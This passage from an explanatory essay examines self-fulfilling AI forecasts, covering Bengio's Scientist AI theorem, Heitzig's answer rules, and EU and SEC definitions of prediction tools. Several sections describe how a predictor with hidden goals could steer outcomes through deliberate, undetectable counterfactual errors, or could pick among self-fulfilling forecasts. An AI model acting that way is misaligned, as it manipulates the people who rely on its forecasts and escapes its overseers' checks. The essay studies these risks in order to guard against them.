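
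Their theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces one. Imagine sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands according to how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share by. Then, at every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

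For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold (both numbers are invented), the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand. This is because the chance within each band is at most the product of the two bounds, C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher.

The hard part is showing that C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users through 100 critical messages to each. This harm requires the guardrail to wrongly approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that would make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

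Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration. It depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. One network judges all 10,000 messages, so a single misunderstanding about one style of reply could produce every mistake. If the mistakes always occurred together, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argue that it would be rare because it would conflict with much of what the predictor has to explain.

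For C, they argue that training could favour the dangerous predictors only by accident, because nothing in it is directed at producing them. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

The theorem also doesn't cover harms that a single mistaken forecast could cause. The newspaper's bank run is one example, and only the guardrail and the scaffold's choice of forecast protect against it. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse either. Even a perfect posterior needs a further assumption, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

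### The same predictor inside an agent

Bengio and colleagues concede that their argument doesn't rule out using the predictor as part of an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had already described how someone could do this by asking the predictor what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting what happened, and asking again. The network itself doesn't change when it is used this way, just as the same language model can be part of both a forecaster and a trader.

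Some of these combinations are intentional. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the predictor as a supervisor within a larger system, where an agent might propose a software patch and the predictor would estimate its likely consequences. It also treats independent checks and operational controls as necessary. LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions.

Critics doubt that the line between predictors and agents is as sharp as the programme suggests. In the discussion under an online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argued that an AI trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player if someone relabels its outputs as "moves", although nothing in the model has changed. Another replied that the risk of creating an agent depends on the training. In this commenter's view, a competent system that learns over years from a company's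 share price will almost certainly become a powerful agent, while a system whose training never depends on the effects of its outputs is much less likely to become one.

The reply is persuasive about how hidden goals might arise, but it doesn't fully answer the chess example. A good classifier of chess moves contains most of what is needed to win, however it was trained. A predictor that accurately forecasts the consequences of every action likewise contains most of what is needed to pursue a goal, though somebody still has to supply the goal and carry out the actions.

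*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further and argues that the system would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also questions the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. That objection is weaker against the 2026 design, whose predictor explicitly models the effects of its published answers.

### An answer about the wrong world

The 2025 proposal relied partly on asking what would happen if someone deleted the answer. Heitzig objected that counterfactual answers describe the wrong world, and this objection applies here too, because people who ask a question expect to read the answer.

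In Heitzig's example of a startup founder, the company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, so an oracle that assumes nobody will read its answer predicts 40%. But investors do read it, and by Heitzig's formula for their reaction, the company's chance falls to about 31%. If the oracle corrected its forecast to 31%, the chance would fall again to about 23%, and further corrections would take it towards 10%.

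Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, although the 80% forecast is unstable. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer 10% or 90%, because they are equally far from 50% and so leave the outcome equally uncertain. But the company will probably fail after one forecast and succeed after the other.

Heitzig proposes a rule that leaves the oracle no choice between answers, because a capable system could use that choice to bring about outcomes it prefers. Heitzig doesn't want to remove the oracle's influence, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers.

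### Reporting a set

Under this proposal the oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the oracle announces the set C. Requiring only that f(C) be one of the values in C is too weak. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet this requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The answer "somewhere between 0% and 100%" always meets it too, but is useless.

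The stronger requirement takes account of how people use a range. A founder who hears "between 10% and 90%" might take only the optimistic end seriously and act on that. Heitzig wants the answer to hold up however the reader narrows it down, and to contain no value that none of these readings could bring about. In symbols,

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

which means that C consists of exactly the reactions to all its subsets. One of those subsets is the empty set, which stands for refusing to answer. The reaction to it is the baseline, 40% in the founder's case, and every acceptable answer has to include it.

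Several sets can meet this requirement, but one of them is always contained in all the others, and the oracle reports that one. It exists because enlarging a set can only add subsets, and therefore reactions, which is the condition that Tarski's theorem needs. The oracle can build the answer up from nothing:

1. Find the baseline, and put it in the set.
2. Take every subset of the values collected so far, and work out the reaction to each.
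3. Add any new reactions to the set.
4. Repeat until nothing new appears. If the values keep approaching some limit, include the limit.

The last step can take forever in theory, but if the oracle reports intervals with rounded ends, such as whole percentages, the process always stops. (For the limit in step 4 to complete the answer, small changes in the announced set must produce small changes in the reaction. Otherwise the oracle has to continue from there.)

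Suppose that readers who see a range react only to its highest value. The chance of the event is then 0.3 plus half that value, and without an answer it is 0.3. The set grows as follows:

| Highest value so far | Reaction |
|---|---|
| No answer | 30% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 45% | 52.5% |
| 52.5% | 56.25% |
| 56.25% | 58.1% |
| Limit | 60% |

If the answer has to be an interval, it is 30% to 60%. A range of 30% to 50% would be too narrow, because readers would react to the 50% and the chance would become 55%, which is outside the range. A range of 30% to 70% would be too wide, because the chance would not exceed 65% however readers interpreted it.

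Requiring an interval slightly weakens the original requirement. The strict answer is the list of separate values in the table's right-hand column, continued indefinitely, plus 60%. The interval also includes values, such as 35%, that no reading of the answer would lead to.

After the oracle announces "30% to 60%", readers react to the 60% and the real chance becomes 60%. The answer is correct, but a forecast of 60% would also have come true and been more informative. No other single forecast would have come true, so the oracle had no choice between accurate single forecasts, but the rule still made its answer less precise. The rule gives a single number when the forecast has no influence or when the baseline is already a fixed point.

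### Choosing the rule

In the founder's case, Heitzig assumes that investors react to the middle of a range, but that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the company's chance back towards 40%. The smallest acceptable set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, which the process never reaches because the baseline is below the unstable point at 80%.

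Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every single forecast that would come true, which gives an answer of 10% to 90%. Under Heitzig's formula, the company's chance is about 41% if the oracle publishes this wide range and about 22% if it publishes the smallest set. The oracle has no choice under either rule, but whoever selects the rule can nearly double the company's chance. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, but fixing one in advance for all questions gives much less room for manipulation than choosing afresh each time.

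Heitzig suggests that Scientist AI's scaffold could use such a rule in place of audited judgement when several forecasts would come true. The fit isn't exact, because that scaffold publishes one number and Heitzig's oracle publishes a set. But together the two proposals suggest that a predictor is safe if its training doesn't reward it for its effects and its answer rule doesn't let it choose between them.

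This condition concerns whether a predictor has a choice, not whether it influences outcomes. In the worked case, the oracle raised the chance of the event from 30% to 60% without choosing anything. If the definition of "oracle" covered only predictors that have a choice, this one would remain in the imagined world and keep changing outcomes there.

### Answers that nobody gave

Both proposals depend on the predictor's estimates of how people would react to answers it doesn't publish, but only the published answer can be compared with an outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating these hypothetical questions accurately as an open problem, and Heitzig lists it among the questions still to settle.

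An error here can stay hidden. Suppose the network estimates that the founder's company has an 85% chance if the oracle refuses to answer, when the real figure is 40%. Heitzig's procedure then starts above the unstable point and arrives at a range close to 90%. Investors read the forecast, and the company's chance rises into that range. Because the oracle answered, nobody learns what would have happened if it had refused. Auditing the answer rule wouldn't reveal the error either, because the scaffold applied the rule correctly.

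A network without goals might make this error by accident, but one with hidden goals could make it on purpose, so the answer rule also needs something like Bengio's training conditions. The commenter with the chess example also worried that several models of the world might fit the data equally well and a very capable system could pick among them without anyone noticing. The true posterior avoids this by averaging over all of them, but a network that only approximates the posterior might not.

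Both proposals also rely on refusal being more neutral than it is. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail compares the risk of giving each answer with the risk of silence, which they assume is the cautious option. If another forecaster has already published a 90% chance of a bank run and depositors believe it, the risk is about 90% whether or not Scientist AI publishes the same figure. The guardrail therefore detects almost no increase in risk and lets the forecast through. For the same reason, two systems could both approve the forecast if each expected the other to publish it. The safety theorem covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the interaction of several to future work.

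Heitzig's baseline has the same weakness. In the worked case, suppose that people who got no answer from the oracle would turn to another forecaster, who would say 60%. The chance without an answer would then be 60% instead of 30%, and the oracle's answer would be 60% instead of a range from 30% to 60%. To restore the original range, someone would have to specify that the baseline leaves out other forecasters too, and decide which ones.

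## Two regulators draw a line among prediction tools

Two regulators recently had to define which prediction tools their rules cover. The European Commission published guidelines on what counts as an AI system under the EU's AI Act, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule for the software that brokers and investment advisers use with their customers. Both wanted to regulate products and firms, not to ask an oracle safe questions, so their boundaries may be sensible law even if they would be useless for describing an imagined world. The texts are still useful here because they divide up much the same range of systems, and lawyers and companies have looked hard for places where the wording fails.

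### How the EU defines an AI system

The AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, dated 29 July 2025, split that definition into seven parts. An AI system runs on a machine, works with some autonomy, has objectives of some kind, and may keep adapting after release. It also "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence physical or virtual surroundings.

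Several of these parts exclude very little. A program that waits for someone to enter data and then works out an answer by itself is autonomous enough, and it doesn't have to adapt after release. But the system must be a machine, so a human forecaster could never qualify, however influential.

Making predictions isn't enough to make software an AI system either. The Commission's guidelines define a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, which ordinary software has produced for decades. Whether a system qualifies depends mostly on the word "infers", which the Commission takes to refer mainly to how developers built the system. They must have used machine learning or a method that reasons from knowledge encoded by experts. A program that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system.

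The definition would exclude the fund's selling program from the flash crash, because it followed a fixed instruction. Excluding it also suits a definition of oracles, since the program predicted nothing. But the same test would probably exclude a program that published a crash warning whenever prices fell 5% in an hour, even if millions of investors acted on the warnings.

### Averages, polls and weather models

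The guidelines also exclude from the definition "simple prediction systems", which learn from data but whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. One always predicts that a share will trade at its historical average price. Another uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. Developers use averages like these as a baseline to check whether a more advanced model is worth having.

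Other passages exclude software that checks the validity and statistical significance of opinion polls, and physics-based weather models in which a learned component approximates processes such as turbulence to speed up the forecast. The Commission's reasons for these exclusions have little to do with whether a forecast can affect what it describes:

| Excluded system | Reason for excluding it | Could publishing the result change the outcome? |
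|---|---|---|
| Average past share price | A basic rule performs as well | Yes, if traders trust it |
| Last week's average temperature | A basic rule performs as well | No |
| Software that analyses opinion polls | It only describes data | Yes, if voters react to the poll |
| Weather model with a learned component | It speeds up an established method | No |

The first two systems use the same arithmetic, but only one of them can affect what it predicts. Suppose a share has averaged $100 over the past year and now trades at $80. A widely trusted program predicts $100, and buyers respond by pushing the price up to $90, which cuts the program's error from $20 to $10. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature can't improve its own accuracy in this way.

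The guidelines also exclude software that calculates a population average from a survey, as a simple poll does. To publish a figure that stays correct after voters see it, a pollster would need to estimate how they will react, as the 1954 solution requires. Software that learned those reactions from past elections would be more likely to count as an AI system. Correcting for the poll's influence could therefore turn the software into an AI system under the guidelines, even though the uncorrected poll also influences voters.

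The weather exclusion does not cause problems for defining an oracle. A model that learned to forecast entirely from data would presumably count as an AI system, but its forecasts would not affect the weather any more than the older model's do.

### Objections to the exclusions

According to the guidelines, long-established use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), called this reasoning "bizarre" and argued that how long people have used a system should be irrelevant. The guidelines also acknowledge that simple prediction systems may technically rely on machine learning, but exclude them because of how they perform. The ICCL rejected performance as a reason too.

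The Commission's practical defence is that a law covering every average would cover a great deal of ordinary office software. Age is still a poor substitute for simplicity, because complex methods such as language models will also one day have been in established use for many years. The random list of promising pupils showed that performance is a poor guide to influence, so ICCL's objection is even stronger if the definition is meant to identify predictors that change outcomes.

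Readers also disagreed about what the guidelines exclude. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of facts, such as a person's age and income, into a probability. The guidelines mention it in a passage about systems that improve mathematical optimisation. Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025) reported that the guidelines exclude systems based on it. ICCL thought the exclusion applied only to optimisation, so a logistic regression that helped decide who gets public assistance would still be an AI system. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic in which examples the guidelines included and which they excluded. Many risk scores are logistic regressions, so the disagreement affects the kind of predictor that is hardest to classify.

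The European Commission released the first version of its guidelines in February 2025 and promised to update them as new questions arose (*The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025). The July version kept the sentences that ICCL had attacked. The EU then amended the AI Act itself in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises the amendments. It lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans on systems that generate certain sexual material, and simpler paperwork for smaller companies, but no change to the definition of an AI system.

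The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a pending case in which a Bulgarian court asks whether software that helped an expert write a report for the court counts as a high-risk AI system.

### A simple score under EU law

The tumour model from the hospital example is a table of two survival rates, and more patients die once the hospital bases treatment on it. Each rate is an average over past patients, so a basic statistical rule performs exactly as well. The guidelines would probably exclude the model, although they also call for a separate assessment of every system. They would also exclude Armstrong's averaging oracle for the same reason, even though its announcements affect the outcomes it averages.

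Wisconsin's dropout warnings would almost certainly count as high-risk AI under the EU AI Act if a European school system used them. Their developers trained models on student data, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that education is one of the Act's high-risk areas. Researchers found no clear effect of the warnings on graduation, so of these three predictors, the EU definition would cover only the one with the least evidence of influence.

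Simple averages can sometimes stay in an imagined world without oracles. An average that never changes is much like the fixed predictor that Hudson and Treutlein suggested putting in the oracle's place. Updating the average with each new outcome creates a problem, because the program then learns from prices or survival rates that it helped to produce. The EU definition doesn't separate these two kinds of average, since it treats adapting after release as optional.

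Other parts of EU law do consider influence. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes draft guidelines that treat credit scoring and insurance pricing as high-risk uses but exempt systems that don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. That test would be much more useful for sorting predictors, but it applies only to software that already counts as an AI system, so it would probably never apply to the tumour table.

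Data protection law doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition. EU Law Radar describes the SCHUFA case, in which a credit agency supplied only a probability and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the probability was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, even a tool as simple as the tumour table could produce an automated decision if the hospital followed its score, but not if the doctors ignored it.

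Even this test doesn't quite work as a definition of oracles. It concerns decisions about individuals, whereas a newspaper that forecasts a bank run influences thousands of depositors without assessing any of them. It also covers a prediction's influence on the decision, not on the predicted outcome. A hospital might rely completely on a survival score to choose patients' treatment, but the score wouldn't affect their survival if it didn't depend on the treatment.

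### The SEC's "covered technology"

The SEC published its proposal in July 2023. Its *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* describes the proposal as a way to protect investors from conflicts of interest. For example, a trading app might learn which prompts make customers trade more often, and the extra trades could earn the firm money at the customers' expense. Firms would have had to find such conflicts and eliminate them or neutralise their effect. Disclosing them to customers would not have been enough.

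The proposed rule applied to "covered technology", meaning any analytical or computational method, from an algorithm to a table of correlations, that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes."

Unlike the EU definition, the SEC's depends on what a tool does and hardly at all on how developers built it. The SEC said its definition included lookup tables as well as large language models. It also included a spreadsheet that used past market returns to recommend how customers should divide their money.

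The rule applied only when a firm used the technology in dealing with an investor, so a program that forecast the firm's own need for cash was exempt. The rule also didn't cover technology that only informed customers, such as a web page showing an account balance.

The SEC's commissioners approved the proposal three to two. InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* names the dissenters as Mark Uyeda and Hester Peirce, who both thought it too broad. Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, called its reach "breathtakingly broad" and said it seemed to cover a simple electronic calculator and perhaps even an abacus. Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, asked whether the SEC really meant to include Excel spreadsheets and formulas for pricing securities.

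The calculator objection is fair for uses that predict nothing, such as adding up a customer's shares. But an adviser who multiplies $10,000 by 1.05 twenty times and tells the customer to expect about $26,500 after 20 years is using a computational process to forecast an investment outcome. A calculator, like a language model, can fall on either side of the line depending on how someone uses it.

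Many people besides the two dissenters found the definition too broad. Caroline Crenshaw, a commissioner from the majority who read all the public comments, acknowledged this in *Remarks at the SEC Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Industry* (2025). She had also been asking financial firms how they defined AI, and reported that "No one is on the same page."

### Why the SEC withdrew the proposal

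On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said it did not intend to issue final versions and that any future action would need a new proposal.

The breadth of the definition can't fully explain the withdrawal, because the other withdrawn proposals dealt with matters such as cybersecurity, environmental disclosures and the safekeeping of clients' assets. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* links the withdrawals to the SEC's new leadership under Paul Atkins and to President Trump's January order pausing pending federal rules. According to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* (2025), most observers had already doubted that the new commission would adopt them.

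The legal site Free Writings reports that the previous chair, Gary Gensler, had promised to revise the rule to address complaints about its breadth and propose it again. Those complaints therefore seem to have stopped the first version, and the change of leadership would probably have ended a narrower one too.

### Earlier cases under the SEC's wording

The EU excludes an average share price, but under the SEC's definition it would have been covered technology as soon as a broker used it to guide a customer. The tumour table would also have met the first half of the SEC's definition, and would have failed the second half only because survival isn't an investment outcome. An equally crude table would have been covered if a broker had used it to advise customers which shares to sell. So the SEC's wording handles simple but influential scores better than the EU's, though it also covers many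 spreadsheets that don't affect prices.

The rule might have covered the flash crash program, which directed trades but predicted nothing and so couldn't have been an oracle. The newspaper that forecasts a bank run would have been exempt, because the rule applied only to brokers and investment advisers.

Even for covered technology, the SEC planned to look only for conflicts of interest. Under the proposal, as quoted in Peirce's notes, a conflict would exist if the technology took the adviser's own interest into account. A broker with no stake in a bank could therefore have used an unbiased model to warn every customer that the bank's shares were about to collapse, and would have complied with the rule even if the customers all sold and caused the collapse.

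Regulators can adopt a wide definition more easily than someone describing a world without oracles, because they can vary what they require of the systems it covers. Peirce cites the SEC's own estimate that firms with simple technology would need 25 hours of work to comply at first, compared with 350 hours for firms with complex technology. The European Commission likewise expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Someone imagining a world without oracles can't put spreadsheets in a lighter category, and must either remove a given spreadsheet or leave it for people to use as a guide.

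## Where each test draws the line, and the cost of error

The two regulators classified tools mainly by how developers built them and what firms used them for. The earlier cases suggest six other tests. A predictor might count as an oracle because:

- it only answers questions
- it exceeds some level of capability
- its predictions move outcomes
- it chooses among fixed points
- its effects feed back into its training
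- its answers are correlated with those of other predictors

In the table below, "capable" means able to forecast many kinds of questions about as well as the best human forecasters. This is one of many possible thresholds.

| Case | Only answers | Capable | Moves outcomes | Chooses among fixed points | Effects feed back | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
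| Opinion poll | Yes | No | Slightly | No | No | Yes |
| Market on whether someone finds a partner | Yes | No | Possibly | Its traders can | No | No |
| Fund's selling program in the flash crash | No | No | Makes no predictions | No | No | No |
| Hospital's tumour table | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only if retrained | No |
| Wisconsin's dropout warnings | Yes | No | Not clearly | No | Possibly | No |
| Armstrong's averaging oracle | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
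| Score-maximising newspaper AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it prefers 97% | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| AI forecaster in a sealed archive | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI trader on Kalshi | No | Probably | Moves prices | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
| One of ten laboratories' oracles | Yes | Yes | Little by itself | If there are several | Yes | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | If it works | If people read it | Its scaffold does | As data, not as a reward | Unknown |

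The fund's selling program is the only case that fails all six tests, and no case clearly passes them all.

### Mistakes and checks

Each of the six tests is both too wide, because it counts some harmless predictors as oracles, and too narrow, because it misses some predictors that can seriously change what they predict.

The "only answers questions" test wrongly includes the weather model and leaves out the AI trader on Kalshi, even though the trader's forecasts might be identical to those of a system that only prints them. An outsider can apply this test by looking at what the system is connected to, if the company allows it, but can't tell from the published answers alone whether the company also trades on them.

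Outsiders can measure a system's capability through forecasting tournaments, at least if its developers enter it. But a capability threshold would count the forecaster in the sealed archive as an oracle, even though nobody reads the archive, and miss the tumour table, which led to 20 more deaths in the worked example.

The test of moving outcomes is very wide. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on performative prediction, predictions affect outcomes whenever they concern people. The test would therefore count even the opinion poll in the earlier election example, which changed the result by only 0.6 points. It can also miss a laboratory's oracle. If readers treat ten oracles as interchangeable, removing any one of them changes no outcomes, because people read the other nine.

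An outsider can sometimes measure influence without the company's help. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 volunteers. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42% on average. The experiment worked because different people could see different pages. A forecast of share prices is harder to study because everyone trades at the same price, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

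Whether a predictor chooses among fixed points is more closely related to the danger, but much harder to check, because an outsider would need to know the reaction function and the reason for the choice. This test wrongly includes Scientist AI if its published rule for choosing works as intended. It misses the newspaper AI because the 97% forecast isn't a fixed point.

An outsider would need the training records to check for feedback into training. Wisconsin built new models every year, so any effect of its warnings could have entered later data, but researchers found no clear effect. This test would count Wisconsin's predictor even though its warnings may have changed very little. It would miss the tumour table until the hospital retrained it, after the harm had begun. The test also needs careful wording for Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues forbid using the effects of published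 predictions as a reward but still want the predictor to model those effects.

### How many oracles are there?

Correlation is the easiest of the six to check from outside, because anyone who can ask several systems the same questions can calculate it. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters.

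The comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two people who independently forecast 50% for every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors. Still, a correlation this high suggests that consulting a second company's model adds less than it seems to.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, convert a correlation into a number of independent forecasters. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth

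n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the earlier formula for averaging forecasts in another form. Ten copies of a small Llama model had a correlation of about 0.70, which makes them worth 1.4 independent forecasters. Going up to forty copies left the figure almost unchanged. Between models from different families the correlation was 0.40, so ten such models would be worth about 2.2.

Much of the similarity came from preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one small model, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The models had to pick the true answer from a pair, often on questions about popular misconceptions, so the figures may not apply to forecasts.

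Correlated forecasters aren't necessarily influential. Spiro also examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but Spiro didn't detect any influence from the models beyond the crowd's general shift towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

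Defining an oracle by correlation wrongly includes weather models, which may all miss the same storm because they use the same observations. It also wrongly excludes Armstrong's averaging oracle, which resembles no other predictor but still determines where outcomes settle.

Correlation is more useful for deciding which near-copies to remove along with one's own oracle.

### The trade-off in numbers

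The following figures are illustrative. They extend the earlier price model, in which the index is 60 without oracles and ten equally influential oracles together add 0.4 points for each point they forecast. Suppose that 10 of the 60 points come from ordinary human analysts, whose reports encourage people to buy. An oracle asked for the index in a world without oracles could then give three answers:

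- **93.75** if the imagined world leaves out only the oracle being asked
- **60** if it leaves out all ten oracles
- **50** if it leaves out the human analysts too

If 60 is the intended answer, the narrowest boundary gives a result 33.75 points too high and the widest gives one 10 points too low. If the definition misses m of the ten oracles, the answer becomes 60/(1 − 0.04m), which is 68.2 when it misses three and 71.4 when it misses four. Mistakenly removing the analysts distorts the answer more than missing three oracles does, but less than missing four.

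The balance changes if the analysts matter more or the oracles matter less:

| Points the oracles add per point forecast | Points due to analysts | Only own oracle removed | All ten removed | Analysts removed too | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 93.75 | 60 | 50 | Too narrow |
| 0.4 | 40 | 93.75 | 60 | 20 | Too wide |
| 0.1 | 10 | 65.9 | 60 | 50 | Too wide |
| 0.1 | 2 | 65.9 | 60 | 58 | Too narrow |

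If the analysts are worth 10 points, the two errors are equal when the oracles add about 0.16 points per point forecast. Below that rate, removing only one's own oracle gives a result closer to 60 than removing the analysts as well.

Many analysts now use AI in their research, so even the 60 depends on whether they keep those tools in the imagined world. If 4 of their 10 points depend on AI tools that world lacks, the index there is 56. The person asking the question has to specify which case they mean.

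### When each error is worse

The size of an error in points doesn't show how much harm it does. In this model, if all ten oracles publish 93.75, the real index is 97.5. An investor who wants to know the real index would much rather have 93.75 than 60. Under the narrow boundary, the prediction fails to describe a world without oracles, but the oracle still has no choice because there is only one fixed point.

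Missing an oracle is more dangerous when there are several fixed points. Suppose instead that buyers follow whatever oracles they can find. The index goes to 100 if the oracles forecast 70 or more, and to 40 if they forecast less. Without oracles it is still 60, or 50 if the analysts are missing too. If the definition misses one oracle that is a close copy of the one being asked, the two will give the same answer, so 100 and 40 would each be correct in the imagined world. Something other than accuracy will then determine which one the oracle reports.

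Removing the analysts in this case gives 50 as the only possible answer, which is 10 points too low because the intended answer is 60. Publishing either number would make the real index fall to 40. A wide enough boundary leaves the oracle with only one possible answer, but publishing that answer can still do harm.

The worst outcomes of a narrow boundary involve very capable oracles that look for predictable futures. Hubinger and colleagues point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Hudson and Treutlein suggest a partial safeguard. If an oracle predicts that a plan will end badly for the people considering it, they will drop the plan and the prediction will fail, so forecasts that come true would tend to look good to their readers. But this gives little protection in a market crash, where each shareholder who believes the forecast is better off selling, even though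 they would all be better off if nobody sold.

A boundary that is too wide mostly makes the oracle less useful, because it may perfectly describe an imagined world instead of the one we live in. Heitzig raises this objection to counterfactual answers in general, and it becomes stronger if the imagined world also lacks analysts, polls and spreadsheets.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that a model predicting only human work can't safely produce anything that no conceivable group of people could. They suggest that it might still match what a very capable group could do in about five years under perfect conditions. They hope this is enough to help align the next generation of AI, but the limit rules out some of the answers people would most want from a superhuman oracle. If the restrictions make an oracle too weak, its users may turn to a less careful competitor, so a wide boundary can also reduce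 safety.

Some predictors left in the imagined world give the oracle no choice. A human analyst who always forecasts a rise and a tumour table that never changes are facts for the oracle to predict, like the price of copper. The oracle can work out both outputs without considering its own answer. It can't do this for a close copy of itself, or for a system that is trying to predict the oracle's answer. This is a good reason to leave the analysts in, unless they would only repeat what an oracle told them.

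Erring toward a wide boundary therefore makes sense for a powerful oracle if several forecasts could come true and similar systems are in use. For a simple risk score, or a question with only one fixed point, a narrow boundary does less damage than a wide one, which would remove half of what people rely on.

### Measuring influence by degree

Instead of drawing a line, one could give each predictor a score for its influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define such a score for companies that run algorithms. List the actions a company could take, such as switching to a different prediction model. For each action, work out how much each person's outcome would change, and take the average over everyone. The company's performative power is the largest of these averages:

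P = max over actions f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is person u's outcome now, z_f(u) is their outcome if the company takes action f, dist is the chosen measure of the difference, and E is an expected value. (Strictly, P is the upper limit of the averages, in case no single action reaches it.)

For example, suppose all 2,000 drivers follow the earlier route planner's advice, and it currently sends them down the main road, which takes 25 minutes. Sending them all down the back road would take 30 minutes, a change of 5 minutes each. No other way of dividing the drivers would change the average driver's time by more, so the planner's performative power is 5 minutes.

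This score gives some evidence about safety without anyone having to inspect the system for goals. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering people can lower a company's average prediction error by at most 4LP compared with only fitting past data, where P is the company's performative power and L limits how fast the error can change as people's outcomes change. A predictor with almost no influence therefore has almost nothing to gain from manipulation, at least if its only objective is accuracy.

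The score depends on what is measured. If the outcome is each driver's choice of road rather than their journey time, the planner can change it for all 2,000 drivers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this flexibility as an advantage because the same definition suits many kinds of power. Hardt and colleagues leave open how best to choose the actions, people and outcomes for a particular market. A regulator can make those choices case by case, but a general definition of an oracle would need them settled in advance.

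A more serious problem is that predictors with little power individually can have a lot together. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two companies offering perfect substitutes compete until neither has any performative power. In another, companies that collude regain the power of a monopoly. Oracles built from the same model could have a similar combined effect without colluding, because they would tend to give the same answers.

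Suppose the price model's readers react as strongly to one oracle as to ten. Removing any one of the ten leaves the index at 100, so each scores zero. Someone who removed them one after another would see the index stay at 100 through the first nine removals and might reasonably conclude that oracles don't matter, but removing the tenth would lower it to 60. Measuring the whole group's influence avoids this mistake, but requires knowing which predictors belong to the group.

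### Different boundaries for different purposes

The boundary could also depend on what the answer is for. Medical researchers already face this choice. *Prediction meets causal inference* considers what "a patient's risk" could mean: the risk with no treatment, the risk under current standard treatment, or the risk of something happening before treatment starts. Each assumes something different about treatment, and none suits every decision.

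*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* says that doctors deciding whether to start treatment need to know the patient's risk without it. The prediction should therefore describe a world that leaves the treatment out. The paper's example is QRISK, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Guidelines recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for anyone whose risk is above 10%.

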